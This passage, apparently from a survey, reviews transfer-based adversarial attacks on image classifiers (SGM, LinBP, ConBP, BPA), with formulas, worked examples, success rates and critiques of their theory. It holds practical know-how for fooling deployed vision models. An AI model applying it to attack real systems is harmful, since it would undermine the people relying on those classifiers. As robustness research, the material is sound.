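| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 25.92 | 54.97 | 50.05 | 68.40 | 71.05 | 80.50 |

Adding SGM to MI gains 12 to 22 points, and adding it to DI gains about the same. Adding it to the two combined gains 6 to 10 points, partly because there is less room for improvement. An attacker who already uses MI does better on Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2 by adding DI than by adding SGM.

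These gains don't come from changing the image more, since MI changes it far more than SGM does and transfers less well. All the attacks have the same limit on how much any single pixel value can change, but they use it to different degrees. The root mean square change, on the 0–255 scale, was 6.29 for PGD, 7.71 for SGM and 12.55 for MI. SGM's change is larger than PGD's, probably because its steps cancel each other a little less often.

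SGM helps less in a single-step attack. With examples from DenseNet-201, it raised FGSM's success from 31.21% to 37.91% on Inception-v3, and from 81.51% to 87.73% on DenseNet-201, the surrogate itself. SGM can outperform FGSM on the surrogate because the surrogate's loss isn't linear over a budget of 16. When Wu and colleagues varied ε from 1 to 64, one-step SGM fooled the surrogate more often than FGSM except when ε was below about 2, where the linear approximation is most accurate. In the ten-step attack, SGM was slightly less successful than PGD on DenseNet-201, at 99.67% compared with 99.89%.

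Wang, Mo and colleagues later added SGM to 31 newer attacks, using γ = 0.6 and leaving the budget, number of steps and step size unchanged. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and Inception-v3 as the victim, SGM raised the success rate of SIA, which transforms each block of the image differently, from 45.64% to 57.84%. It raised that of FMAA, which disturbs the surrogate's hidden features, from 39.45% to 58.20%. Masking the surrogate's unimportant parameters instead helped much less, raising SIA to 46.08% and FMAA to 41.15%.

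SGM can also help targeted attacks. In 300-step attacks against Inception-ResNet-v2, it raised the success rate of Logit from 34.26% to 55.71%, but that of CFM, a stronger attack, only from 69.89% to 71.97%. The contrast was similar for untargeted examples crafted on ResNet-50, DenseNet-201 and Inception-v3 together. SGM raised the feature attack's success rate on SENet-154 from 61.70% to 90.32%, but SIA's on Inception-v4 only from 90.56% to 90.78%. SGM may do little for an attack that already transfers well. All of these numbers come from the group that invented SGM.

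### Choosing the decay factor

Wu and colleagues tried values of γ from 0.1 to 1.0 against VGG-19, SENet-154 and Inception-v3. With DenseNet surrogates, success tended to rise as γ fell to about 0.5 and then declined. With ResNets, it kept rising until γ reached about 0.2. Lowering γ from 0.5 to 0.2 raised the rate at which examples from ResNet-152 fooled Inception-v3 from 44.84% to 57.22%.

The formula suggests why too much decay hurts. As γ approaches zero, every factor 1 + γf′ approaches 1, and only the path that skips all the modules remains. In the worked example, the result would be 1 whatever the three derivatives were. The backward pass would then ignore how the modules respond to a change in the image, although they contain much of what the network has learned about the classes. Wu and colleagues similarly say that moderate decay directs the attack towards low-level information,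 which transfers better, but that the attack still needs some of the high-level information that separates the classes.

They also reason that ResNets need stronger decay than DenseNets to bring out the gradient from their skip connections. This nearly restates the finding, and it doesn't predict the decay value for either architecture.

An attacker can't tune γ on the victim without querying it, but can tune it on a second network of their own. They craft images on the surrogate with several values of γ, count how many fool the second network, and keep the best value. This works if the best γ is roughly the same for different victims, and in these experiments it was. With DenseNet-201 as the surrogate, tuning γ against VGG-19 gave 0.5, which was also the best value against SENet-154.

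Wu and colleagues used the same procedure when they attacked three surrogates at once. They chose γ for ResNet-34 and ResNet-152 by attacking DenseNet-201, and γ for DenseNet-201 by attacking ResNet-152, so they needed no network outside the ensemble. SGM combined with DI fooled Inception-v3 93.08% of the time, compared with 87.53% for DI alone.

Wang, Mo and colleagues found the same pattern with ResNet-50. Tuning against ResNet-152 gave γ = 0.2, which also worked well against DenseNet-201. They conclude in the main text that the best γ depends mostly on the surrogate, but write in an appendix that it depends mostly on the victim. The appendix is probably a slip, because tuning on a stand-in would be unreliable if the best γ depended mostly on the victim. Their γ of 0.6 was a compromise across several kinds of architecture, so their ResNet-50 results probably understate what a tuned SGM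 can do. The victims in these tests were ImageNet classifiers, so an attacker facing a system trained on other data has less reason to trust a value tuned this way.

### Do more skip connections mean more transfer?

Wu and colleagues also claim more broadly that the more skip connections a surrogate has, the better its adversarial examples transfer. As evidence, they cite comparisons within each family: ResNet-34 beats ResNet-18, ResNet-152 beats ResNet-101 and ResNet-50, and DenseNet-201 beats the smaller DenseNets. They also note that DenseNets beat ResNets, and they count about 30 times as many skip connections in DenseNet-201 as in ResNet-152.

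Within a family, though, a network with more skip connections also has more layers and more parameters, and any of these could affect transfer. ResNets and DenseNets differ in even more ways, including whether layers add their features or concatenate them. Adversarial examples from DenseNets transferred better than those from ResNets even under plain PGD, which doesn't treat skip connections differently.

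ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 both have 16 residual blocks, so comparing them gives a rough check on whether the number of skip connections explains transferability. Under SGM, they reached success rates of 43.43% and 36.71% on Inception-v3, a gap that the number of skip connections can't explain. Unlike ResNet-34, ResNet-50 uses "bottleneck" residual modules, which narrow the features before the main convolution and widen them again afterwards. ResNet-34 also beat ResNet-101, which has 33 blocks. Under plain PGD, the success rates of ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 differed by only 0.18 points, less than the variation between runs, although ResNet-101 has about twice as many blocks.

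Which surrogate works best also depends on the victim. Against VGG-19, the older attacks did much worse as the ResNet surrogate grew from 18 to 152 layers. Wu and colleagues suspect that adversarial examples transfer best between similar architectures, so shallow surrogates suit shallow victims. Against all three defended victims, SGM alone transferred less well from ResNet-152 than from DenseNet-201, but SGM combined with TI transferred better from ResNet-152.

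Isolating the effect of skip connections would require varying their number while holding depth, module design and accuracy roughly constant. The ResNet-18 experiment uses one fixed network and tests a narrower claim, that the gradient through a network's skip connections transfers better than the gradient through its modules. The evidence for this narrower claim is much stronger. Skip connections may still not be essential, since SGM also helps on Inception-v3, which has no skip connections but does have parallel paths of different lengths.

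### Low-level features

Wu and colleagues attribute SGM's success to the kind of information that skip connections carry. A network's early layers respond to simple, low-level features, and its later layers build features more closely related to the classes. A skip connection copies its input forward, so low-level features survive deep into the network, and the gradient that flows back through the connection is more closely tied to them. If different networks share more low-level features than high-level ones, a perturbation aimed at the low-level features should transfer better.

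Success rises and then falls as γ decreases, which fits this account but also fits others. A long path multiplies the derivatives of many modules, each of which depends on the surrogate's particular weights. Short paths might transfer better because they contain fewer of these derivatives, whatever kind of feature they carry. The 2020 experiments didn't measure which features the perturbations disturbed.

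Wang, Mo and colleagues used SmoothGrad, which maps the pixels that influence a prediction by averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image. The maps for two DenseNets and two ResNets differed, which they take as a reason why ordinary attacks transfer poorly. When they applied SGM to DenseNet-121, the highlighted region spread from small patches to more of the image as γ fell. ResNet-50's confidence in the true class fell from 41.35% at γ = 1 to 0.40% at γ = 0.7 for an image of a Granny Smith apple, and from 19.71% to 5.86% for an image of toilet tissue.

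They illustrate this with only four images, on which the networks were on average 87% to 99.5% confident. They also describe the change as a move from local to global features, which isn't obviously the same as a move from high-level to low-level ones, because low-level features such as edges are usually local. Both descriptions can hold if SGM disturbs many small features across the image, but the maps don't establish that.

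### The data-distribution theory

The extended paper also offers a mathematical argument. It starts from the idea that networks classify reliably only on images like those they trained on. An attack that moves an image away from the typical images of its class should therefore trouble many networks at once. Zhu, Sun and Li proposed a measure of this in 2022, the alignment between the adversarial direction and the direction away from the data. In the notation used here it is

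A = −E[(∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₂) · ∇ₓ log p(x|y)],

where p(x|y) is the probability density of images with label y and E averages over the data. The vector ∇ₓ log p(x|y) points towards more typical images, so A is large when the attack points the other way. Wang, Mo and colleagues print the definition without the minus sign, but their description of it requires one.

They prove that, under certain assumptions, some γ between 0 and 1 gives SGM an alignment at least as large as that of the exact gradient. They assume a model with two inputs, two classes and a single residual block, ŷ = x + g(x), and a hinge loss, which is zero once the score for the true class reaches 1 and grows linearly below that. They also assume that the derivative matrix of g has a Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) of at most 1, and that each second derivative of g along one axis is at least zero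 and no larger than the mixed second derivative.

Wang, Mo and colleagues acknowledge that this is one explanation in a specific setting. That setting is very different from a ResNet. A single block has no long paths, so the proof doesn't cover the weights γᵏ for k above 1. The limit on the norm would also exclude a module derivative of −1.6, the value that reversed the step in the worked example.

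The proof is also little help in choosing γ. It shows that the exact gradient's alignment is at most zero and that SGM's alignment approaches zero as γ does, so SGM can match or exceed the exact gradient's alignment if γ is small enough. In the experiments, however, very small values of γ hurt transfer.

A further difficulty is that a residual module made of convolutions and ReLUs is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. Every term in the proof's expression for the alignment contains a second derivative, so for such a module the expression is zero for both SGM and the exact gradient. The proof therefore gives no reason to prefer either.

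## Ignoring ReLU in the backward pass (2020–2021)

SGM only works on surrogates that have skip connections, or at least parallel paths of different lengths. ReLUs are more common, and they also affect the gradient by blocking it wherever their input is negative. In 2020 Guo and colleagues introduced linear backpropagation (LinBP), which runs the forward pass as usual but the backward pass as if some of the ReLUs were absent. They arrived at it while testing the linearity hypothesis, Goodfellow and colleagues' idea that adversarial examples transfer because networks behave almost linearly.

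### Removing the ReLUs altogether

If linearity makes adversarial examples transfer, a more linear surrogate should produce examples that transfer better. Guo and colleagues took a VGG-19 that classified 93.34% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly and removed every ReLU from its last two convolutional blocks. This left the other layers and the weights unchanged but made the later part of the network linear.

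Removing the ReLUs made the network less accurate, so Guo and colleagues fine-tuned it (continued its training). After different numbers of epochs (passes through the training images), they crafted adversarial examples on it and tested them on a wide ResNet, a ResNeXt and a DenseNet. From the first epoch onwards, the examples transferred better than those from the original VGG-19. Transfer peaked at around epoch 80, just after a cut in the learning rate, and then fell. They attributed the fall to overfitting, presumably of the weights to the training images.

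The table gives attack success rates in per cent at ε = 0.03. The VGG-19 victim is the original network, with all its ReLUs.

| Surrogate | FGSM on VGG-19 | FGSM on wide ResNet | I-FGSM on VGG-19 | I-FGSM on wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original VGG-19 | 66.68 | 39.52 | 99.96 | 64.32 |
| ReLUs removed, no fine-tuning | 45.00 | 28.70 | 90.86 | 76.70 |
| ReLUs removed, best epoch | 82.28 | 55.38 | 99.66 | 91.36 |

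Before any fine-tuning, removing the ReLUs hurt the single-step attack but raised the iterative attack's success on the wide ResNet by 12 points. This fits the earlier suggestion that iterative attacks overfit to the surrogate.

The rise and fall in transfer during fine-tuning is limited evidence that linearity helps, because fine-tuning also changes the weights, and the length of training may affect transfer by itself. Fine-tuning the original VGG-19 for just as long would have separated the effect of training from that of linearity. Better evidence comes from the network that Guo and colleagues trained from scratch without the late ReLUs, which still gave more transferable examples than the original after its training had converged. But when they fine-tuned only the linear part and froze the earlier layers, transfer rose briefly and then fell below that of the original VGG-19, so a linear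 final part doesn't guarantee better transfer.

Guo and colleagues considered the hypothesis partially verified, but one of their NeurIPS reviewers doubted that it was the right hypothesis. On this reviewer's reading, Goodfellow and colleagues used linearity to explain why adversarial examples exist and why one perturbation works on many images, but explained transfer between networks by the similar functions that the networks learn. The experiment also changed only the surrogate, and the victims kept all their ReLUs. It therefore supports the practical claim that a more linear surrogate helps, but gives little evidence about how linear the victims are.

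### Linearising only the backward pass

Removing more ReLUs makes the surrogate less accurate, and the gradients of an inaccurate surrogate look less like the victim's. Guo and colleagues avoided this trade-off by leaving the forward pass alone. Suppose each layer i multiplies its input by a weight matrix W_i and then applies ReLU, except for the last layer, d, which has no ReLU. Let M_i be the diagonal matrix of ones and zeros that holds the ReLU derivatives of layer i. If z is the network's output, the exact gradient is

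∇ₓL = W₁M₁ · W₂M₂ · … · W_d₋₁M_d₋₁ · W_d · ∂L/∂z.

LinBP drops these M's from some layer k onwards:

∇̃ₓL = W₁M₁ · … · W_k₋₁M_k₋₁ · W_k · W_k₊₁ · … · W_d · ∂L/∂z.

The factor ∂L/∂z comes from the true prediction, so the surrogate keeps its accuracy and needs no fine-tuning.

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show the difference. Let the input be (1, 1), the hidden weights (1, −2) and (0.5, 0.5), and the output weights 1 and −0.4, and treat the output as the loss. The hidden units receive 1 − 2 = −1 and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which ReLU turns into 0 and 1, so the loss is −0.4. In the exact backward pass only the second unit passes gradient back:

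−0.4 · (0.5, 0.5) = (−0.2, −0.2).

LinBP also lets the first unit's gradient through:

1 · (1, −2) − 0.4 · (0.5, 0.5) = (0.8, −2.2).

The first sign flips. A signed step along the exact gradient lowers both inputs, while LinBP raises the first and lowers the second.

Whether the flip helps depends on the step size s. The exact step raises the surrogate's loss by 0.4s. The LinBP step leaves the loss unchanged until s reaches 1/3, because the first hidden unit stays off until then. After that the loss climbs quickly, and beyond s ≈ 0.385 the LinBP step raises it more than the exact step does. At s = 0.5, the loss is −0.2 after the exact step and 0.1 after the LinBP step. The exact gradient doesn't account for a larger step switching the first unit on, because it describes the network only at the starting point, where that unit has no influence.

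Suppose a victim has the same weights but adds 1.5 to the first hidden unit's input. This unit is on before the attack starts, so the victim's exact gradient is (0.8, −2.2). A small exact step computed on the surrogate raises the victim's loss by 1.4s, and a small LinBP step by 3s. If the victim's first unit were off as well, a small LinBP step would not raise the victim's loss. LinBP therefore helps when units that are off in the surrogate are on in the victim, or turn on during the attack.

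The reviewer who questioned the hypothesis also pointed out that LinBP is a case of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Athalye, Carlini and Wagner devised BPDA in 2018 to attack defences that spoil the gradient. The attacker runs the defence in the forward pass but replaces it with a better-behaved function in the backward pass. Guo and colleagues used the connection to explain why LinBP sometimes fools the surrogate more often than the exact gradient does. In a single step at ε = 0.03, LinBP fooled the VGG-19 surrogate with 92.50% of images, compared with 66.68% for FGSM.

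Against other networks, LinBP did about as well as the surrogate with its ReLUs removed and the best amount of fine-tuning. With I-FGSM, LinBP fooled the wide ResNet 91.60% of the time and the DenseNet 89.86% of the time, compared with 91.36% and 90.44% for the fine-tuned surrogate. An attacker would have to test on the victim networks to find the best fine-tuning epoch, whereas LinBP uses an ordinary trained network without fine-tuning.

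### Residual networks and the choice of starting layer

In a residual block, dropping M changes the balance between the two branches. Guo and colleagues write the block as z + W_bᵀσ(W_aᵀz), where σ is ReLU and W_a and W_b are the residual module's weights. Its exact derivative is 1 + W_aMW_b, which becomes 1 + W_aW_b without M. In later layers M can consist mostly of zeros, so dropping it may enlarge the module's contribution many times over, while the skip connection still contributes 1. The module then outweighs the skip connection in the gradient, whereas SGM reduces the module's share.

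Guo and colleagues therefore rescale the module's part and use

1 + αW_aW_b, with α = ‖W_aMW_b‖₂ / ‖W_aW_b‖₂.

The factor α shrinks the linear version of the module's derivative to the size of the exact derivative. Each block has its own α, which follows from the gradients and needs no tuning. If every input to the ReLU is positive, M changes nothing and α = 1.

For example, take two components of a gradient and compare the lengths of the vectors instead of the matrices. Suppose the skip connection passes back (0.2, 0.5), and the module passes back (0.3, 0.4) with its ReLU and (1.2, −1.6) without it. The module's two vectors have lengths 0.5 and 2, so α = 0.25 and the rescaled module gradient is (0.3, −0.4). Adding the skip connection's gradient gives (0.5, 0.1). Without α, the sum would be (1.4, −1.1), and its second component would have the opposite sign. The rescaling keeps the new direction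 of the module's gradient but prevents its extra length from outweighing the skip connection's gradient.

With a ResNet-50 surrogate and ε = 0.1, leaving out α lowered the average success rate on other ImageNet networks from 96.89% to 81.36%, which is still much higher than plain I-FGSM's 63.08%.

The attacker must also choose the layer k from which to ignore ReLUs. Guo and colleagues linearised the last two blocks of VGG-19 and the last eight of ResNet-50's 16 residual blocks. They took the position from the intermediate level attack (ILA), a 2019 method that starts from a finished adversarial example and pushes its effect on one hidden layer further in the same direction. ILA's guideline for picking that layer uses only the surrogate, so an attacker needs no access to the victim. On both surrogates, success on the victims depended on the position, and at its best positions LinBP matched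 or beat ILA.

Another reviewer asked why the method should leave the early blocks unchanged. A possible reason, judging from the formula, is that with k = 1 the product W₁W₂…W_d is the same for every image, so the image can affect the gradient only through ∂L/∂z. For a network with ten classes, every gradient would then be a mixture of the same ten patterns (apart from the influence of any max-pooling layers, which LinBP doesn't change). Starting very late has the opposite drawback of leaving the gradient almost exact.

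### Success rates on other networks

On CIFAR-10, Guo and colleagues used VGG-19 as the surrogate and five newer networks as victims. They tested only on images that all the victims classified correctly. At ε = 0.03, LinBP raised I-FGSM's average success rate from 51.53% to 78.38%. ILA reached 73.54%, and TAP, an older attack that disturbs several hidden layers at once, reached 73.93%. The hardest victim was a 272-layer PyramidNet, trained with heavy data augmentation. I-FGSM succeeded against it 16.60% of the time, while LinBP succeeded 41.30% of the time, just above TAP's 40.00%.

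For ImageNet, they used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and again averaged the results over five other convolutional networks. They ran 300 steps of size 1/255 and used the decay factor that worked best for SGM. The rates are in per cent.

| Attack | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 22.18 | 38.64 | 63.08 |
| SGM | 32.03 | 52.12 | 81.40 |
| TAP | 33.78 | 64.12 | 94.09 |
| ILA | 40.98 | 67.76 | 93.16 |
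| LinBP | 46.24 | 75.53 | 96.89 |
| LinBP + SGM | 52.04 | 78.88 | 97.56 |
| LinBP + ILA + SGM | 57.64 | 84.72 | 98.66 |

To combine LinBP with SGM, they multiplied the module's part by a further decay factor γ, so that a linearised block contributes 1 + γαW_aW_b. The table uses γ = 0.5, which did better than 0.3. At ε = 0.03 the combination beat LinBP alone by almost 6 points and SGM alone by 20. The two methods therefore correct partly different faults. SGM changes how much of the gradient goes through the modules, while LinBP changes its direction inside them.

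One reviewer thought ε = 0.1 was too high for a main result, and objected that the first version used only one surrogate per dataset and had no momentum baseline. The gain is clearer at smaller budgets, since TAP and ILA also exceed 93% at ε = 0.1. The appendix adds more surrogates. With Inception-v3 at ε = 8/255, LinBP raised PGD's average success rate from 24.18% to 51.40%, slightly above ILA's 49.12%, but at 4/255 ILA reached 22.96% and LinBP 19.90%. LinBP also helps DI with momentum, raising its average success rate from 52.22% to 79.95% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ε = 0.05.

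LinBP helps much less with single-step and targeted attacks on ImageNet. With FGSM at ε = 0.03, it raised the average success rate only from 26.24% to 28.60%. For targeted attacks at ε = 16/255 with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the success rate rose from 0.23% to 6.74%, a large relative gain but still a low rate. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, it stayed below 1%.

*Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) is less favourable to LinBP. It tested the method on ten surrogates, attacking the other nine networks each time with ε = 8/255. It reports the victims' accuracy on images that every victim had classified correctly, so the success rate is 100% minus that accuracy. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the average success rate was 12.21% for I-FGSM, 24.16% for LinBP and 27.44% for SGM, which reverses the 2020 order of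 LinBP and SGM. Hostility to LinBP can't explain the result, since all three of its inventors are among the paper's authors. The choice of victims may be part of the reason, because five of the nine aren't convolutional networks, whereas the 2020 victims all were.

How well LinBP works also depends heavily on the surrogate. In the same benchmark, it raised the success rate by less than a percentage point with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. On seven newer surrogates, including several transformers, it did slightly worse than plain I-FGSM. These networks use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU, so the backward pass has fewer blocked gradients for LinBP to restore. The differences between surrogates grew much larger when the attack also used momentum and random changes to the image. LinBP then raised the average success rate from 66.36% to 81.19% on ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional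 network, but cut it from 47.02% to 9.90% on EfficientNetV2-M.

### The convergence theory

LinBP also fools the surrogate itself in fewer steps. Li, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical View of Linear Backpropagation and Its Convergence*, try to explain this speed mathematically. They study a network with one hidden layer,

g(x) = Vσ(Wx),

where the entries of the matrices W and V are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. They assume that an optimal adversarial example x* exists, and let the attack minimise

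L(x) = ½‖g(x) − g(x*)‖₂².

The attack moves the network's output at x towards its output at x*. Each step is xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ − η∇L(xₜ)), where η is the step size. The step uses the gradient itself, not its sign.

The central calculation averages the gradient over the random weights. Let Θ be the angle between x and x*. Up to a constant factor, the average exact gradient is

(x − x*)/2 + (Θx* − (‖x*‖/‖x‖) sin Θ · x)/(2π),

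and the average LinBP gradient is

(x − x*)/2.

On average, LinBP therefore moves directly toward x*, while the exact gradient has an extra term. With x = (1, 0) and x* = (0, 1), the LinBP step is proportional to (−0.5, 0.5) and the exact step to about (−0.34, 0.25), which is shorter and points slightly away from the target. The signs are the same, so a signed attack would move identically with either gradient for these two points.

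The theorem further assumes that the components of x* are normally distributed, that those of the starting image are normally distributed around zero, and that η is small enough. If xₜ and x̃ₜ are the images after t steps with the exact gradient and with LinBP, then

E‖x* − x̃ₜ‖₁ ≤ E‖x* − xₜ‖₁,

so LinBP is at least as close to x* on average. This doesn't conflict with the fact that the exact gradient gives the steepest initial change in the loss, because the theorem measures distance to x* and not loss.

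For η to be small enough, the accumulated extra term must be smaller than the distance LinBP still has to cover, for every component and every step up to t. That distance shrinks by a constant factor at each step, so the condition becomes harder to meet as the attack goes on. Li and colleagues give no explicit formula for the permitted η, but note that the condition is more likely to hold when t is small.

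The proof also replaces the gradient with its average over random weights at every step. This is strictly valid only at the first step, because afterwards the image depends on the particular weights. The result is therefore most reliable as a description of typical behaviour early in an attack.

Li and colleagues first checked the theorem on simulated networks with 100 inputs, 20 hidden units and 10 outputs. Over ten random draws, LinBP approached x* faster. Its gradients were about 1.65 times as long, which alone could explain the speed, but LinBP was still faster after they normalised gradient length.

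They then attacked four CIFAR-10 networks in the white-box setting, with steps of 2/255. After five steps, LinBP fooled ResNet-50 on 90.23% of images, compared with 66.97% for the exact gradient. After ten steps at ε = 0.05, the rates were 98.67% and 86.25%. LinBP also did better on VGG-16, DenseNet-161 and MobileNetV2, but after 500 steps both methods reached 100%. A companion theorem covers training a one-layer network. In practice, training with LinBP was faster at first and ended at about the same accuracy, but LeNet-5, a small network, failed to converge when the learning rate was increased tenfold.

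### Faster optimisation and transfer

The theory explains, at most, why LinBP optimises quickly on the surrogate. It does not model a victim network, since g(x) and g(x*) come from the same network with the same weights, and none of the experiments tests transfer. A theory of transfer would have to include a second network with different weights and show that the first network's LinBP gradient agrees with the second network's gradient better than the first network's exact gradient does.

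Speed can't account for the main transfer results either. Guo and colleagues ran 100 steps on CIFAR-10 and 300 on ImageNet, enough for the success of I-FGSM to level off. At ε = 0.03, I-FGSM with the exact gradient fooled VGG-19 on 99.96% of images and ResNet-50 on 100%, but its adversarial examples transferred far less well than LinBP's. More steps wouldn't have closed the gap, so LinBP must reach different perturbations, not just the same ones sooner. Faster progress may well add to the benefit in attacks of five or ten steps.

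*Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) addresses transfer more directly. It studies interactions between parts of a perturbation, meaning how much their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. It offers a proof that LinBP produces perturbations with smaller interactions than an ordinary multi-step attack does, and treats small interactions as a common reason why such methods transfer. The proof covers a simplified LinBP that takes infinitely many, infinitely small steps. It also relies on a matrix of second derivatives, which LinBP doesn't strictly have because its forward and backward passes belong to different functions.

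## Smoother derivatives for ReLU and max-pooling (2021–2023)

LinBP sets the derivative of each later ReLU to 1. This replaces the zeros that block the gradient at negative inputs and removes the jump from 0 to 1 where the input crosses zero. Guo and colleagues attributed the better transfer to linearity, but either change alone might be enough. From 2021, two groups tried curved derivatives instead, one to remove the jump and the other to restore the blocked gradient.

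### Removing the jump

The replacement came from research on defence. In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) studied networks that train on adversarial examples to become more robust. They kept ReLU in the forward pass but used the derivative of softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU, in the backward pass. A one-step attack reduced an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy to 16.9% with the exact gradient and to 12.9% with the softplus derivative. Both attacks had white-box access, so the result doesn't show whether the softplus derivative improves transfer.

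Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *Backpropagating Smoothly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, used the same swap in transfer attacks and called it ConBP. Write s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) for the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Softplus is log(1 + e^(βz))/β, and its derivative is

s(βz) = 1/(1 + e^(−βz)).

The parameter β sets how steeply the derivative rises. A very large β brings it close to ReLU's step. As β approaches zero, the derivative approaches ½ everywhere. On a plain chain of layers, this leads to the same signed steps as LinBP, because multiplying the gradient by a positive constant doesn't change any sign.

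In the two-unit network used earlier to illustrate LinBP, the exact gradient was (−0.2, −0.2) and LinBP gave (0.8, −2.2). With β = 0.5, the unit whose input is −1 passes back 0.38 of its gradient, and the unit whose input is 1 passes back 0.62. The result is

0.38 · (1, −2) − 0.4 · 0.62 · (0.5, 0.5) ≈ (0.25, −0.88),

which has LinBP's signs. Once β exceeds about 1.61, the first sign flips back and the step is the exact one.

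Zhang and colleagues first compared ConBP (β = 0.5) with LinBP on a VGG-19 surrogate, changing progressively more ReLUs, starting with those nearest the output. The table gives the average success rate (%) on six other ImageNet networks. Plain I-FGSM reached 37.7%.

| ReLUs changed | LinBP | ConBP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.5 | 37.0 |
| 3 | 46.7 | 41.7 |
| 7 | 43.0 | 45.8 |
| 9 | 23.7 | 46.3 |
| 15 | 17.5 | 54.7 |

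LinBP does better when it changes only one or three ReLUs, which is closer to how its inventors use it. With 15, it fools even the surrogate only 66% of the time, while ConBP still fools the surrogate every time. This is probably because LinBP's gradient depends less on the image with each layer it changes, whereas ConBP's softplus derivative still varies with each unit's input.

ConBP's lead over LinBP was larger on ResNet-50, but much of it came from how the gradient was balanced between residual modules and skip connections. At ε = 0.05, when neither method rescaled the modules' gradient, ConBP's average success rate on five other networks was 75.2% and LinBP's was 45.8%. With the rescaling that Guo and colleagues recommend, the rates were 82.4% and 73.4%, so the gap shrank from 29 points to 9. The softplus derivative is always below 1, so ConBP probably inflates the modules' share of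 the gradient less than LinBP does and needs the rescaling less.

Nearly all of these success rates are whole percentages, which suggests a test set of about 100 images, so a lead of a few points could be chance. The 2023 benchmark by Li and colleagues used 5,000 images and found a smaller advantage. With I-FGSM at ε = 8/255, ConBP beat LinBP by 26.5% to 24.2% on ResNet-50, 14.5% to 13.3% on VGG-19 and 9.0% to 7.1% on Inception-v3. Against a stronger baseline that added momentum and several random changes to the image, neither derivative made any practical difference on VGG-19. The success rate was 51.7% with the exact gradient, 51.8% with LinBP and 51.9% with ConBP.

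Zhang and colleagues conclude that a continuous derivative is enough to improve transfer, whether or not it is linear, and that LinBP's success is therefore poor evidence for the linearity hypothesis. The second conclusion is fairly well supported, since a clearly non-linear derivative does at least as well as a constant one. The first is too strong, because the softplus derivative does more than smooth the jump. At β = 0.5 it also lets through 38% of the gradient at an input of −1 and 18% at −3, where ReLU lets through nothing.

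Xie and colleagues had already designed a function, SmoothReLU, that separates the two effects. Its derivative is αz/(1 + αz) for positive inputs and zero for negative ones, so it has no jump but still blocks the gradient wherever ReLU does. Zhang and colleagues didn't run a transfer attack with this derivative, which would have tested the effect of continuity alone.

### Restoring the zeros

In *Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability*, Wang, Tong and He (2023) hypothesize that adversarial examples transfer less well because ReLU and max-pooling layers truncate the gradient, setting parts of it to zero. They tested this on a ResNet-50 surrogate by adding truncation and by removing it.

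To add truncation, they set randomly chosen components of the gradient to zero between the third and second of the network's four stages (groups of residual blocks). To remove it, they replaced randomly chosen zeros in the derivative of ReLU or max-pooling with ones. They ran each test with FGSM, I-FGSM and MI. The table shows the average success rate, in per cent, on six normally trained victims. These averages are calculated from their raw figures, whose starting values match those for MI.

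| Probability | Extra masking | ReLU zeros restored | Max-pooling zeros restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.5 |
| 0.1 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 36.8 |
| 0.3 | 32.9 | 39.2 | 37.3 |
| 0.5 | 31.8 | 40.9 | 34.9 |
| 0.9 | 25.4 | 40.7 | 30.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 40.9 | 29.8 |

Masking the gradient lowers transfer slowly. Discarding half of the gradient reduces transfer by less than two points. Discarding all of it necessarily reduces transfer to zero, because the image never changes and the victim models had classified all the clean images correctly.

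Wang, Tong and He report that all three attacks did best when every zero in ReLU's derivative was restored, as in LinBP, though in these figures the success rate levels off once each zero is restored with probability 0.5. Restoring half the zeros at random does not make the derivative smooth, yet it helps as much as LinBP's constant derivative. The gradient that ReLU blocks therefore seems to matter more than the jump in its derivative, which also bears on ConBP.

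The max-pooling results support the hypothesis less well. Success peaks when the replacement probability is around 0.3 and then declines. Wang, Tong and He write that it stays above the ordinary backward pass throughout, but on these six victim models, replacing every zero does worse than replacing none. Even the peak may depend on the attack. With PGD, a replacement probability of 0.3 gave an average success rate of 21.9%, compared with 22.2% for the exact gradient. Less truncation is evidently not always better, and the values that replace the zeros also matter.

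### A derivative for each layer

Wang, Tong and He concluded that the replacement should depend on the values in the network. Their method, the Backward Propagation Attack (BPA), leaves the forward pass unchanged and gives ReLU and max-pooling new derivatives.

For ReLU they take the derivative of SiLU, an activation function that multiplies its input by the sigmoid of that input, z · s(z). The product rule gives

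b(z) = s(z) · (1 + z(1 − s(z))).

At z = 1, for example, s(z) is about 0.731, so b(1) ≈ 0.731 · 1.269 ≈ 0.93. The table lists this derivative with the others.

| Input z | ReLU | LinBP | ConBP, β = 0.5 | BPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 1 | 0.18 | −0.09 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.93 |

BPA's derivative is closer to ReLU's than ConBP's is, except just around zero. A unit with an input of −1 passes back only 7% of its gradient, so in the two-unit network BPA gives about (−0.11, −0.33), which has the same signs as the exact gradient.

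SiLU's derivative is negative at z = −3, so a gradient of 0.4 that reaches a unit with that input leaves as −0.04. Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2017), in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*, locate SiLU's lowest point at about z = −1.28, and the extremes of its derivative, roughly −0.1 and 1.1, near z = −2.4 and 2.4. BPA therefore restores gradient to units with inputs between −1.28 and 0 and reverses it for units with inputs below −1.28. The areas under the derivative's curve in these two ranges cancel, because SiLU is zero at z = 0 and approaches zero for very negative z. If negative inputs were spread evenly, BPA would add no gradient overall.

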